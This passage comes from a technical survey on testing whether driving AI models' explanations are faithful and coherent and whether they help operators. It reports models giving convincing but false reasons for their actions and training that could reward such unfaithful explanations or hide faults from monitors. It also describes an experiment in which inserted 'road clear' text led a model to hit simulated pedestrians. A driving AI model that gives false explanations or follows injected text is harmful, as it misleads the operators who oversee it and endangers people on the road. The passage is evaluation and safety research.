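| Pedestrian only | Keeps its speed | Stops |
| Neither | Keeps its speed | Keeps its speed |

Both cars still stop when the pedestrian cited in the explanation is removed. An engineer who ran only this test would wrongly reject the second controller's explanation. Removing the van reveals the difference between the two controllers, so the test also has to cover objects that the explanation doesn't mention.

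### Agreement without influence, and influence without agreement

AutoVLA nearly always drives in the direction it states, but changing the meaning of its reasoning has little effect on where it drives. Alpamayo-1.5 does respond to such changes, even though its stated direction barely predicts where its trajectory ends. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) used different measures and also found that an explanation can agree with the action without influencing it, or influence it without agreeing. It tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator.

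Their measure of agreement checks whether the text and the trajectory match in accelerating, holding speed or slowing down, and it counts ambiguous cases as agreement. ORION's agreement was between 74% and 100% for every kind of scene and distance. Alpamayo-1.5's fell to 47% within 10 metres of a crossing pedestrian, and to 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a car blocking the lane. Much of this disagreement arose because the car had already slowed to a crawl while the text still called for slowing down. An operator would hardly consider that a contradiction.

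They then replaced ORION's text, which showed that the text influences the trajectory but its meaning doesn't. They took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. This shortened the distance that ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by almost the same amount, 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts", which occurs in every text that ORION generated on that road, shortened it by 0.85 metres. Of the texts they wrote by hand, only the one telling ORION to accelerate made it brake more than usual.

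Alpamayo-1.5 changed its planned trajectory in the direction the text's meaning called for. On an empty road, a text about a pedestrian shortened the planned distance over two seconds by 0.35 metres and a text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres, while a text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The KAIST results don't include this information, because ADE and FDE don't measure whether a trajectory moved towards what the edited text called for. When the text about a car was present throughout a drive, the vehicle Alpamayo-1.5 was driving was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds.

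That influence can be dangerous, because a model that acts on its reasoning also acts on the mistakes in it. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on a simulated road and kept inserting text that said the road was clear. With this text, Alpamayo-1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, although it had stopped every time when using its own text. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane. The effects are probably smaller on real roads, because the Alpamayo models learned from real video and may perceive simulated scenes less accurately, which would make them rely more on the text.

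Under the definition used here, an explanation can be causally faithful without this kind of influence. The decision has to depend on the pedestrian, but it need not depend on the sentence about the pedestrian. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes driving VLAs that produce text and trajectory from the same visual features without feeding the text into the trajectory, partly because writing the text first is too slow. If the features that register the pedestrian cause both the sentence and the braking, the model would fail the editing test even though its explanation is accurate, because editing the sentence would not change the trajectory.

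Weak influence doesn't show that an explanation is false, but it removes one reason to expect the explanation to stay true. When the trajectory depends on the text, errors in the two have some tendency to occur together, but when they only share a cause, the explanation can stop matching the trajectory in scenes unlike the training data, where an operator most needs it. For a model like AutoVLA, an engineer should give more weight to tests that remove objects from the scene than to tests that edit the text.

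### How large is a 19% effect?

Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and action as weak, partly because even the strongest edit moved Alpamayo-1.5 only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and most changes would look small next to it. The model has presumably had little or no training with every camera black, so some of its response may be a reaction to an unusual input.

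The "mistake" edit moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did. Whether that is a large effect depends on what the edit changed. If it changed a one-metre nudge to the left into a one-metre nudge to the right, following it fully would move the endpoint 2 metres, so the model did what the edit said. If it changed a stop at the crossing into keeping speed, following it fully would move the endpoint 65 metres, so the model barely responded.

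An average also doesn't show how the effect varies between scenes. Suppose an edit turned a full stop into keeping speed in one scene out of 40 and did nothing in the other 39. The mean ADE would be 25 / 40, or about 0.63 metres, almost the same as "mistake" produced. A text that completely controls the car in one scene out of 40 can therefore have the same mean as a text that always has a slight effect, though a safety driver would need to be told very different things about them. It would be more informative to count the scenes in which the car carried out the manoeuvre that the edited text called for.

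### Planning that barely needs the reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) took about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, the benchmark on which Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net, and had GPT-4.1 write reasoning for each. They then trained versions of the same vision-language model with different parts of the data missing, and scored their driving out of 100 over three seconds in simulation.

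| What the model had | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, and text giving the car's motion and route | 92.4 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.6 |
| The same without reasoning or images | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning, but no text about motion or route | 79.2 |

The model without visual input of the road drove as well as the model with it. Song and colleagues' Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis is that current training teaches these models to plan from the car's motion and route, and that the reasoning is a by-product.

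They also intervened on a trained model by replacing the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. This lowered the score only from 92.4 to 92.2. In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The model's trajectory then turned the opposite way, but its reasoning still supported the original turn in every sample they inspected.

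The mirrored paths are the most convincing evidence, because the text and the trajectory visibly diverge. The driving scores are harder to interpret. A car's speed and recent path largely determine where it will be three seconds later, so a model without camera input can score well as long as nothing unexpected happens. Song and colleagues accept this and attribute it to the benchmark. But if losing the cameras doesn't show up in the scores, losing the reasoning can't be expected to either. A high score after the decision was swapped also doesn't show that the trajectory stayed the same, since two different trajectories can both score well. Manalu and colleagues make the related objection that comparing separately trained models can't establish whether one model's trajectory depends on its own text.

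*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports something close to the decoupling hypothesis for finished models. When texts calling for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration were inserted in the same scene, the trajectories were nearly identical as long as the model had either the images or the car's recent motion. The texts slightly influenced the OpenREAD model once its images were removed, but they did not influence Alpamayo-1.5 under any conditions.

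This contradicts both the KAIST and the Uber results. A half-metre shift may count as "nearly identical" in one study and as an effect in another, or the inserted text may never have properly reached the part of Alpamayo-1.5 that generates the trajectory. KAIST and Uber both checked their methods by feeding each model its own unedited text, which guards against false effects but not against missed ones. Before trusting a finding of no influence, an engineer also needs to test the same software with an edit known to move the trajectory. On Alpamayo-1.5, the two positive results seem stronger, because one was measured after subtracting the effect of paraphrasing and the other showed shifts that matched the meaning of the text. The size of these effects on real roads is still uncertain.

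### Rewarding agreement during training

If learning from examples doesn't tie the model's written reasoning to its trajectory, developers can reward the model when the two match. *Alpamayo-R1* describes NVIDIA's version of this method. The model generates several combinations of reasoning and trajectory for the same scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Software converts each trajectory into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and fixed rules extract the intended manoeuvre from the reasoning. The consistency reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. Reasoning that the rules can't interpret also gets 0, so vagueness isn't rewarded.

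Two other rewards apply at the same time. For one, a large reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5 by how well it matches the reference explanation. The other penalises trajectories that deviate from the human driver's, lead to collisions or are jerky.

According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the catalogue page for the newer model, reinforcement learning improved reasoning quality by 45% and consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. The page doesn't give the starting levels. It still has an internal note to update these figures for the 10-billion-parameter model, so they presumably come from a smaller one. According to Nguyen and colleagues, NVIDIA hasn't published how it measures this consistency.

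*Alpamayo-R1* describes the reward, but the released model of the same name was not trained with it. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) confirms that Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning and claims state-of-the-art alignment for the model, but doesn't list the rewards. Nguyen and colleagues describe the training as aimed specifically at agreement between text and action. NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning on the larger Alpamayo 2 Super, which the KAIST study didn't include.

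Alpamayo-1.5 responds to changes in meaning far more consistently than Alpamayo-R1 in the KAIST table, and three to five times as strongly in the Uber study, but its trajectories go to the stated side no more often. Training for agreement seems to have increased the explanation's influence without improving this form of agreement. Bends in the road could account for part of that, since they would hide an improvement in small nudges. The architecture may also contribute, because NVIDIA's method works with trajectory tokens during reinforcement learning, but the separate decoder produces the path on the road, and the improvement may not fully carry over to it.

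The comparison can't isolate the effect of the consistency reward, because Alpamayo-1.5 also has a newer language model and more training data. A fair test would run the text edits on the same model before and after training with that reward. NVIDIA has released training scripts with adjustable rewards, so other groups could try this.

Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes, but did not edit the reasoning text. An annotator judged whether the reasoning had changed and whether it fitted the scene. The trajectories often improved when the reasoning was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. Training with their own reward, which also covers consistency between the intermediate steps, produced scores 4% higher on their measure than training for agreement and 18% higher than training for accurate trajectories alone.

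The reward in *Alpamayo-R1* can't guarantee causal faithfulness, because it measures only whether the text and the trajectory match. A model can reach perfect agreement by making the trajectory follow the text. It can also do so by learning to predict, as it writes the text, the trajectory it will produce from the images, in which case the text doesn't influence the action.

The reward also doesn't depend on the reason given. If the car stops, "Stopping for the pedestrian" and "Stopping for the van" both get a 1. The reward for reasoning quality does depend on the reason, but the reason is compared with a reference explanation, which annotators or other models wrote after watching a human driver. At the crossing, the reference would almost certainly mention the pedestrian. A model that was responding to the van would get a higher grade for citing the pedestrian, so this reward could train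 it to give the false explanation. A reward for faithfulness would need a counterfactual test, such as removing the cited object during training and checking whether the car still stops. This would take a lot of computation and would have to allow for scenes where any of several causes would be enough to stop the car.

It is easier to enforce agreement between the explanation and the action on the road than to train a model to produce it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies monitors that compare a driving VLA's text with its trajectory as the car drives. A car with such a monitor could withhold "Nudging left" when the trajectory goes right, or alert a remote assistant to the mismatch. The monitor would still pass "Stopping for the pedestrian" when the car was stopping for the van, because the trajectory is a stop in both cases.

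## Testing whether the explanation is logically coherent

A monitor that only compares the text with the trajectory would pass "The lane is clear, so the car is stopping" whenever the car stopped. A coherence test checks whether the stated reason supports the action. The simplest coherence tests need only the text, so even a team that buys its controller from a supplier can run them.

There are four main kinds of incoherence, and each takes different information to detect.

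| Kind of incoherence | Driving example | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two statements contradict each other | "The oncoming lane is empty. The car is waiting for an oncoming bus." | The text |
| The reason doesn't support the action | "The car behind is very close, so the car is braking hard." | The text and some knowledge of driving |
| The explanation conflicts with a traffic rule or a physical fact | "Overtaking the bus across the solid line", or "Stopping from 50 km/h within 5 metres", which would take 19 m/s² | Traffic rules, and facts about cars and other objects |
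| The explanation reverses from one moment to the next without a reason | "Waiting for a pedestrian", half a second later "The crossing is empty", then "Waiting for a pedestrian" | Earlier messages and a log of events |

An explanation that conflicts with a traffic rule may still be sound. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on expressing traffic rules in logic, notes that human drivers may have legally valid reasons for breaking a rule, because some rules have exceptions. For example, a car may be legally allowed to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry, and a checker without that exception would reject a sound explanation.

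A reversal can also be sound, for example when a pedestrian steps back onto the kerb. When the manoeuvre or the cited object changes, the check should search the log for an event that explains the change, and flag the message only if it finds none.

### Checking against written rules

*Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) developed programs called reasonableness monitors. Each monitor compares the output of one part of the car, such as a label from the cameras or a plan, with rules and everyday knowledge. It then outputs a verdict and a justification, without access to the inner workings of the part it checks.

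An engineer could apply the same method to explanations. Suppose the light is green, a pedestrian has stepped onto the crossing, and the car's message is "Moving off because the light is green."

1. **Facts.** The monitor stores the scene and the message as short relations: the light is green, a pedestrian is in the car's path, and the car's action is to move.
2. **Rules.** A green light permits the car to move but requires it to yield to pedestrians in the road. A second rule makes moving unsafe whenever a pedestrian is in the car's path.
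3. **Verdict.** The pedestrian is in the path, so moving is unreasonable.
4. **Justification.** The program joins the descriptions attached to the rules it used. Gilpin's example of the result is "Since there is a pedestrian in the road, move is unreasonable."

The message doesn't contradict itself, and a green light is normally a good reason to move off, so a check that used only the text would pass it.

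Gilpin's software extracted 221 candidate rules from the Massachusetts driving handbook, and she kept 90. The monitor was correct on all 24 of her test plans, but these covered only the combinations of four traffic light states, three motions, and whether a pedestrian was present, which are far fewer than the combinations in real traffic.

Monitors for perception check whether the thing described could do what the description claims. The program splits a sentence into actor, verb and object, then looks them up in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. In a later talk, *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures*, Gilpin gives the rule for movement roughly as

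(*x* is animate) and (*x* is near *y*) ⇒ (*x* moves across *y*) is reasonable

"A mailbox crosses the street" fails the coherence test because a mailbox isn't animate. Adding "in a hurricane" makes the sentence pass, because a different rule allows storms to push objects.

This monitor made 18 mistakes on 100 descriptions that Gilpin wrote herself, half of them reasonable. It rejected 10 reasonable descriptions and accepted 8 unreasonable ones. Fourteen of the mistakes came from ConceptNet. In one of these, the monitor accepted that a hamburger could cross the street, because the database listed hamburgers as food and food as a kind of animal. Gilpin points out that the monitor reached this wrong verdict through sound reasoning.

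Any rule-based check can approve reasoning that starts from a false premise. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021) describes a driving system that makes its decisions from commonsense rules and can use those rules to justify each one. The paper compares the system to an unerring human driver, but only if the rules and inputs are correct. Some of the rules check the camera's account of the scene against other sensors and let those sensors override it, which can catch a false premise before the reasoning starts.

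### Reconciling parts of the car that disagree

Gilpin's larger system puts a monitor on each of several parts of the car, and a program called the synthesizer decides between the monitors when they conflict. She tested it on a simulation of the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The real car's radar and lidar had registered the pedestrian about 6 seconds before impact. Its software then made an unexplained reversal, classifying the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle.

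In the simulation, the monitors reached the following verdicts:

- **Vision:** unreasonable, because one object can't be all of those things. The monitor recommended discounting the labels.
- **Lidar:** reasonable. It had detected a large moving object, and the monitor recommended avoiding it.
- **Tactics**, the part that tracks the car's motion: reasonable. The car had been going fast and straight for ten seconds, and the monitor recommended continuing.

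The synthesizer resolves such conflicts using a list of priorities, with passenger safety first. One of its rules classes any large, moving, nearby object as a threat, and another requires the car to avoid threats. The synthesizer therefore followed the lidar's recommendation and advised the car to veer and slow down. It discounted the vision labels but still used the fact that the cameras had detected something there.

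If the reversal had been noticed three seconds before impact, the car, travelling at a steady 43 mph, would have been 58 metres away and could have stopped in time by braking at 3.2 m/s². The software did not determine that emergency braking was necessary until 1.3 seconds before impact, when stopping would have required braking at 7.4 m/s². Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control, and the system wasn't designed to alert the safety driver.

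The simulation is more a demonstration than a test, because Gilpin scripted the changing labels, adjusted the lidar data by hand to represent the bicycle, and set the priorities herself. In a second study, she inserted errors into nuScenes, a public driving dataset, by changing the labels or sizes of about half the objects. With the safety priority, the system was correct on 93.5% of objects, raised false alarms on 4.8%, and missed errors on 1.7%. When it reported everything the monitors flagged, it was correct on 85.6%.

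Errors would be much rarer in a working car, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. If half the objects were correctly labelled, false alarms on 4.8% of all objects would amount to 9.6% of the correctly labelled ones. At that rate, if only 10 objects in 1,000 on the road had a wrong label, the system would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 95 of the other 990, so only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine.

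### Judging whether one sentence follows from another

A rule-based check requires someone to write every rule, and free text can express the same fault in many ways. An alternative is an entailment model, a neural network that takes two sentences and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Given "The oncoming lane is empty" and "An oncoming bus is approaching", it should label the pair a contradiction.

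Entailment models are less suited to checking whether a reason supports an action. "A pedestrian is on the crossing" doesn't strictly entail "The car should stop", because the conclusion also depends on the rule that cars give way at crossings. A strict model would label the pair "neither". A lenient one would accept it, but might also accept pairs that depend on a false rule. Adding the rule to the first sentence solves this, but again requires someone to write rules.

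The other common approach is to give a large language model the explanation, and possibly the images and trajectory, and ask it for a verdict. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro this way in their July 2026 study and trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to imitate its verdicts. They discuss robots in general but tested only cars, using recorded driving data. The models planned six seconds ahead from each recorded scene but did not control a car, even in simulation.

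The judge looks for a fault at each stage of the planner's output, from the scene description to the 24 trajectory points.

| Check | Gemini's agreement with the human majority | Pinocchio's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The description matches the camera image | 87% | 0.81 |
| The justification fits the scene | 87% | 0.78 |
| The named manoeuvre fits the justification | 95% | 0.94 |
| The trajectory carries out the named manoeuvre | 88% | 0.88 |
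| The trajectory fits the justification | 88% | 0.90 |

Four people labelled the same 100 explanations to provide the human majority. The percentages leave out ties, which were presumably the hardest cases. They also look better than they are, because two judges who pass most explanations will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

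κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

For the second check, Gemini's κ was 0.52. Observed agreement was 87%, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. The human annotators agreed with each other about as much, with an average κ of 0.53, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as a fault.

Pinocchio's scores measure how well it reproduces Gemini's labels on 250 held-out examples. Its mistakes therefore come on top of Gemini's.

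### Checking every stage from observation to action

Foutter and colleagues argue for checking every stage, using the example of a fallen tree that blocks the lane. A good explanation would include the tree, the clear next lane and the dashed line between the lanes, and would lead to the conclusion that the car should change lanes. The trajectory would then move into the next lane.

If the judge checked only the last step, a model could describe an empty road, justify a lane change by the weather, and still pass. They therefore call agreement between the named manoeuvre and the trajectory necessary but not sufficient.

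Many models don't achieve even basic agreement between their reasoning and their trajectory, which *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) calls "coherence". The trajectory carried out every action in the reasoning in 3% to 50% of scenarios, depending on the model. Some models planned well even though their trajectories rarely matched their reasoning.

To suppress contradictory reasoning, Foutter and colleagues used Pinocchio's verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning. For each scene, the planner generated 16 answers. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward for each was

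reward = −(average trajectory error in metres) + ln *P*₁ + ln *P*₂ + ln *P*₃ + ln *P*₄ + ln *P*₅

where each *P* is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that the answer passes that check. If all five are 0.95, the logarithms add up to −0.26. If one of them falls to 0.02, they add up to −4.12. A single clear contradiction therefore costs as much as an extra 3.9 metres of trajectory error, and the planner learns to avoid answers that contain one.

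They trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany. They also trained the same starting model with four other rewards for comparison.

| Reward | Trajectory error | Passed all five checks | Description matches image | Manoeuvre fits justification | Trajectory fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 95.1% | 43.2% |
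| Accurate trajectory | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 95.5% | 59.1% |
| Similarity to a reference answer | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 97.4% | 64.8% |
| Text that makes the model's own trajectory more probable | 5.55 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 95.2% | 38.0% |
| Trajectory more probable with its own text than with swapped text | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 95.6% | 58.3% |
| Pinocchio and accurate trajectory | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 97.3% | 71.1% |

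Pinocchio gave the highest overall score with slightly higher trajectory error, though nearly four in ten answers still failed at least one check. It scored higher than the reward for similarity to a reference because it did better on the checks involving the trajectory, although it did worse at making the description match the image. Rewarding text that made the trajectory more probable lowered the overall score, so text can predict the trajectory better without making more sense to a reader.

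These results show less about logical coherence than the headline score suggests. Only the check between the justification and the named manoeuvre compares text with text, and the starting model already passed it 95.1% of the time. Gemini was instructed to fail an answer on this check only if the justification directly contradicted the manoeuvre, so an irrelevant justification would pass. The paper presents the second check as a comparison between the justification and the written description, but Gemini was instructed to use the camera image and ignore the description.

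Gemini also wrote the reference explanations and labelled Pinocchio's training data. People checked its labels on 100 explanations, but Gemini alone scored the final models, so some of the improvement may come from a closer match to the kind of explanation Gemini scores highly.

The test with edited hazards is another reason for caution. The Pinocchio-trained planner's trajectory responded properly in 21 of the 66 scenes and its text in 12, but the judge found a properly connected response in only 5. In at least nine scenes, the planner reacted to the hazard without properly explaining its reaction.

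### Coherent explanations that are no truer

A model can pass a coherence check by reasoning better or just by writing better. Suppose it generates 100 explanations, and 40 of them give the controller's real reason. All 40 are coherent, and so are 30 of the 60 false ones. A perfect coherence check passes these 70, of which 57% are true. Training then makes all 100 explanations coherent without changing the model's driving or the reasons it gives. The coherence score rises from 70% to 100%, but only 40% of the explanations that pass are now true, so passing is weaker evidence that an explanation is true.

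Choosing the most coherent of several candidate explanations has a similar effect. For the planner that misses the pedestrian and stops for the van, one candidate is "Stopping for the pedestrian on the crossing." Another is "Stopping for a vehicle beyond the crossing. A pedestrian is on the crossing but did not affect the decision." The second is true, but a judge would probably prefer the first because a sensible driver would stop for the pedestrian.

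*XCoT-VLA* (2026) uses this kind of selection to prepare training data. Software identifies what the car did from a recorded trajectory, vision-language models suggest plausible reasons, and the method keeps the most consistent one. The chosen reason may be a good guess at why a competent driver slowed down, but this is a poor way to find out why a faulty controller did, because the controller's real reason may not be sensible.

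Further coherence tests can't detect the problem, since the false explanations pass them. The engineer has to find the real reason another way. One option is to edit the reasoning and remove objects, as Manalu and colleagues did, and compare the results for the same model before and after coherence training. If the coherence score rises but removing the cited objects shows that the stated reasons are no more accurate than before, the training has probably improved only the wording.

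A more direct test is to train a test copy of the model to brake for a known reason, such as a vehicle being white. An engineer could confirm the behaviour by changing the colour of vehicles in simulation, then put the copy through coherence training. If the copy still brakes for white vehicles afterwards but its explanations mention pedestrians more often, the training is hiding the fault. In a car built from separate modules, the engineer can delete the pedestrian from the planner's list of objects and leave the camera images unchanged. Any explanation that then gives the pedestrian as the planner's reason is false, even if it is coherent.

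A narrower problem is that a model can learn the quirks of one particular judge. Human raters, or a judge not used in training, can catch this.

### Where a failed check should go

The car should report most failed checks to the engineers, not the driver. If a car generates an explanation every ten seconds and the check wrongly flags 13% of the sound ones, as Pinocchio might, a driver warned about every flag would get about 47 false warnings an hour. When a check fails, the car should usually withhold the reason, show only "The car is stopping", and save the original text with the planner's inputs. *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles*, a later conference paper on Gilpin's method, treats symbolic explanations as a debugging language, and an engineer can use a saved contradiction to trace which part of the car was wrong.

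The system should tell the operator about a failed check when it affects a decision they are about to make. If a stationary car sends a remote assistant a help request that describes the lane as both blocked and clear, the assistant should see both statements, marked as conflicting, and the camera image. A safety driver should get a short alert if the label of an object in the car's path keeps changing, because there may still be time to brake.

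A flawed explanation alone should not trigger an automatic fallback such as slowing down. If the text generator contradicts itself while the planner is driving well, sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), run-time monitors can flag or reject mismatches between language and action, but guaranteed limits still come mainly from rule-based software outside the planner. That software should trigger the fallback based on the detected objects and the planned trajectory. In the Tempe crash, the changing labels were grounds for distrusting the classification, but the car needed to brake because the lidar had detected a large object moving into its path.

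## Testing what explanations do to operators' trust and judgement

An explanation can match the controller's actions and make logical sense without helping the operator decide when to take over. Operators may ignore it, misread it, or lose the time they need to react while listening to it. Engineers can find out whether an explanation helps only by testing it on people. Many published tests used passengers, who have no duty to step in, so their reactions are a poor guide to what a supervising driver would do.

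### What researchers can measure

Reported trust is the easiest measure to collect. After a drive, participants rate how much they agree with statements such as "I trust this car." As with CEMA's survey, researchers can't tell from the answers whether the car deserves that trust.

Researchers can also ask people what the car will do next, as in the later CW-Net studies. *AutoPreview* (Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues, 2021) did this with ten people, who first watched a three-minute simulated drive. Half of them saw a driving program change lanes. The other half saw a car that the program wasn't driving, with arrows showing when the program would have changed lanes. Everyone then marked when the program would change lanes in eight short scenes. The group that had seen the arrows was wrong by 1.00 seconds on average, and the other group by 1.51. Yet the people who had seen the arrows were less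 confident, giving themselves a 70% chance of being within half a second, compared with 80% in the other group. Five people per group is only enough for a pilot, but researchers shouldn't treat confidence as a substitute for accuracy.

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, suggest that "What" and "Why" messages matter more to users than "What If" messages. That may be true of passengers, but "What If" messages probably matter more to an operator, because the decision to take over depends on what the car is about to do.

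Takeovers are the most direct measure of reliance. To score them, a researcher needs a deadline, since a takeover can come too late to prevent a collision, and needs to know what the car would have done otherwise. In a simulator, an engineer can find out by rerunning the scene without the takeover. On the road, nobody can be sure whether a takeover was necessary, although replaying the sensor data gives a good idea. For a remote assistant, approving a bad plan is equivalent to missing a necessary takeover, and rejecting a good plan is equivalent to making an unnecessary one.

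Measures of gaze and workload help to explain the other results. An eye tracker can record that a driver was reading the screen when a pedestrian stepped out, and a questionnaire can record that the driver found the messages tiring. Neither shows whether the driver made the right decision. For example, a driver may look straight at the pedestrian and assume that the car has detected them too.

### When trust rises and judgement gets worse

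An invented trial shows how these measures can conflict. Three groups of safety drivers supervise the same simulated car through the same 120 scenes. The car handles 100 of them, but in the other 20 it will hit something unless the driver takes over in time. The first group gets no explanations, the second gets explanations that sound convincing but often give a false reason, and the third gets explanations consistent with the controller. The table gives averages per driver.

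| | No explanations | Convincing but often false | Consistent with the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct takeovers, out of 20 | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Missed takeovers, out of 20 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Needless takeovers, out of 100 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Trust in the scenes the car handles, out of 7 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Trust in the scenes it doesn't handle, out of 7 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

The convincing explanations raise average trust across all 120 scenes from 4.0 to 5.0. Right decisions rise from 99 (14 + 85) to 102 (8 + 94), because the explanations prevent nine needless takeovers and cause drivers to miss six more necessary ones. A company could truthfully advertise both improvements, even though its drivers would miss twice as many hazards.

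If a missed takeover is *w* times as bad as a needless one, the drivers' mistakes do 6*w* + 15 units of harm without explanations and 12*w* + 6 with the convincing ones. The convincing explanations are therefore worse whenever *w* is more than 1.5. Hitting a pedestrian is far more than 1.5 times as bad as braking for no reason, although a needless emergency stop in fast traffic can also cause a crash.

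The false explanations might only have made drivers more reluctant to take over, without affecting their ability to recognise trouble. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. Let *h* be the share of failing scenes in which the driver takes over and *f* the share of handled scenes in which the driver takes over. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0. The driver's ability to distinguish the two kinds of scene is then

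*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

Without explanations, *d*′ is 0.52 + 1.04 = 1.56. It falls to 1.30 with the convincing explanations, whereas reluctance alone would have left it unchanged. With the consistent explanations it rises to 2.38, although average trust hardly changes. Trust in that group goes up slightly where the car is competent and down where it isn't, which is the "resolution" that Lee and See ask for.

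Any real trial of this kind would have to make the car fail more often than it would on the road. One failure in every six scenes keeps drivers alert. If the car failed once in 1,000 scenes, a driver who took over in 15% of the others would take over needlessly about 150 times for each real failure, and would soon learn to wait longer. Results from a simulator with frequent hazards may therefore overestimate the share of failures that drivers catch on the road.

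### Drivers who have to act while they listen

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested messages on people who were responsible for the car. Sixty-four students with driving licences each drove 12 kilometres in a simulator. They steered throughout, but the car braked automatically when something such as debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. A quarter of them heard "Car is braking" each time. Koo and colleagues call this a "how" message, but it is a "What" message in the terms used earlier. Another quarter heard "Obstacle ahead", a "why" message. The rest heard either both pieces of information in one sentence or nothing.

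Drivers who heard only that the car was braking went over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average, and those who heard both pieces of information did so least often, 1.06 times. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which it wasn't doing. Going over the road edge was the only one of six driving measures on which the groups differed significantly. If the six measures were independent and there were no real effects, at least one would still pass the usual 5% threshold about a quarter of the time, so the result needs repeating.

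If Koo and colleagues are right, showing only "The car is stopping" because the reason is doubtful could be worse for a driver who is still steering than showing nothing. A Level 2 car steers for itself, so its driver can't drift off the road in quite the same way, but they might be slower to take over.

Drivers also rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable when they heard the reason, with average totals of 24.3 against 21.4, apparently out of 40. According to Koo and colleagues, the sentence with both pieces of information produced the safest driving but the worst feelings, because it gave drivers too much to process. Later papers repeat this claim, but Koo and colleagues' own averages contradict it. Higher scores are supposed to mean better feelings, and that sentence scored higher, 15.57 against 11.75, so either the description of the scale or the conclusion must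 be wrong.

Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* gives a better reason to worry about overload. The 39 drivers in its simulator study preferred more information, even though it might have slowed their responses to road hazards.

Time is an even tighter limit. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 2.5 words a second, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes nearly three seconds to say. Like a written reason, it comes too late for the driver's decision at the crossing unless the car starts speaking well before it acts.

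Explaining an action before the car takes it seems to help trust. In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues gave 32 people simulated rides with no explanation, with an explanation before the car acted, with one afterwards, and with a chance to approve or reject the action. Explanations before the action went with higher trust in the car and a stronger preference for it, while anxiety and mental workload did not differ. But the simulated car was at Level 4 or above and never needed anyone to take control, so the participants were effectively passengers. Explanations might still add workload for someone who also has to watch the road.

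For people who do have to take over, an explanation may be most useful after the danger has passed. Du and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Körber and others in which the car explained itself after asking the driver to take over. Trust did not rise significantly, but participants felt that they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. Feeling this doesn't show that their understanding was correct. If it was, the explanations may have given them what they needed for the next takeover, a benefit that measuring only trust would miss.

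### Operators with time to ask

Remote operators can ask why a vehicle is doing something and wait for the answer. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) studied this with underwater vehicles, which operators can't see and which send back little data. Twenty-one experts, including operators and software engineers, watched three recorded missions alongside a text chat in which an operator asked questions such as why the vehicle was spiralling up.

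Seven participants saw detailed descriptions of several possible reasons, and seven saw a detailed description of only the most likely one. The other seven saw several reasons in a few words each, such as that the vehicle was getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth. Every reason came with a confidence level of high, medium or low.

| | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several terse reasons |
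|---|---|---|---|
| How much the explanations helped understanding, out of 7 | 5.31 | 5.00 | 5.86 |
| Whether they were worth reading, out of 7 | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust | 76.7% | 68.4% | 72.0% |

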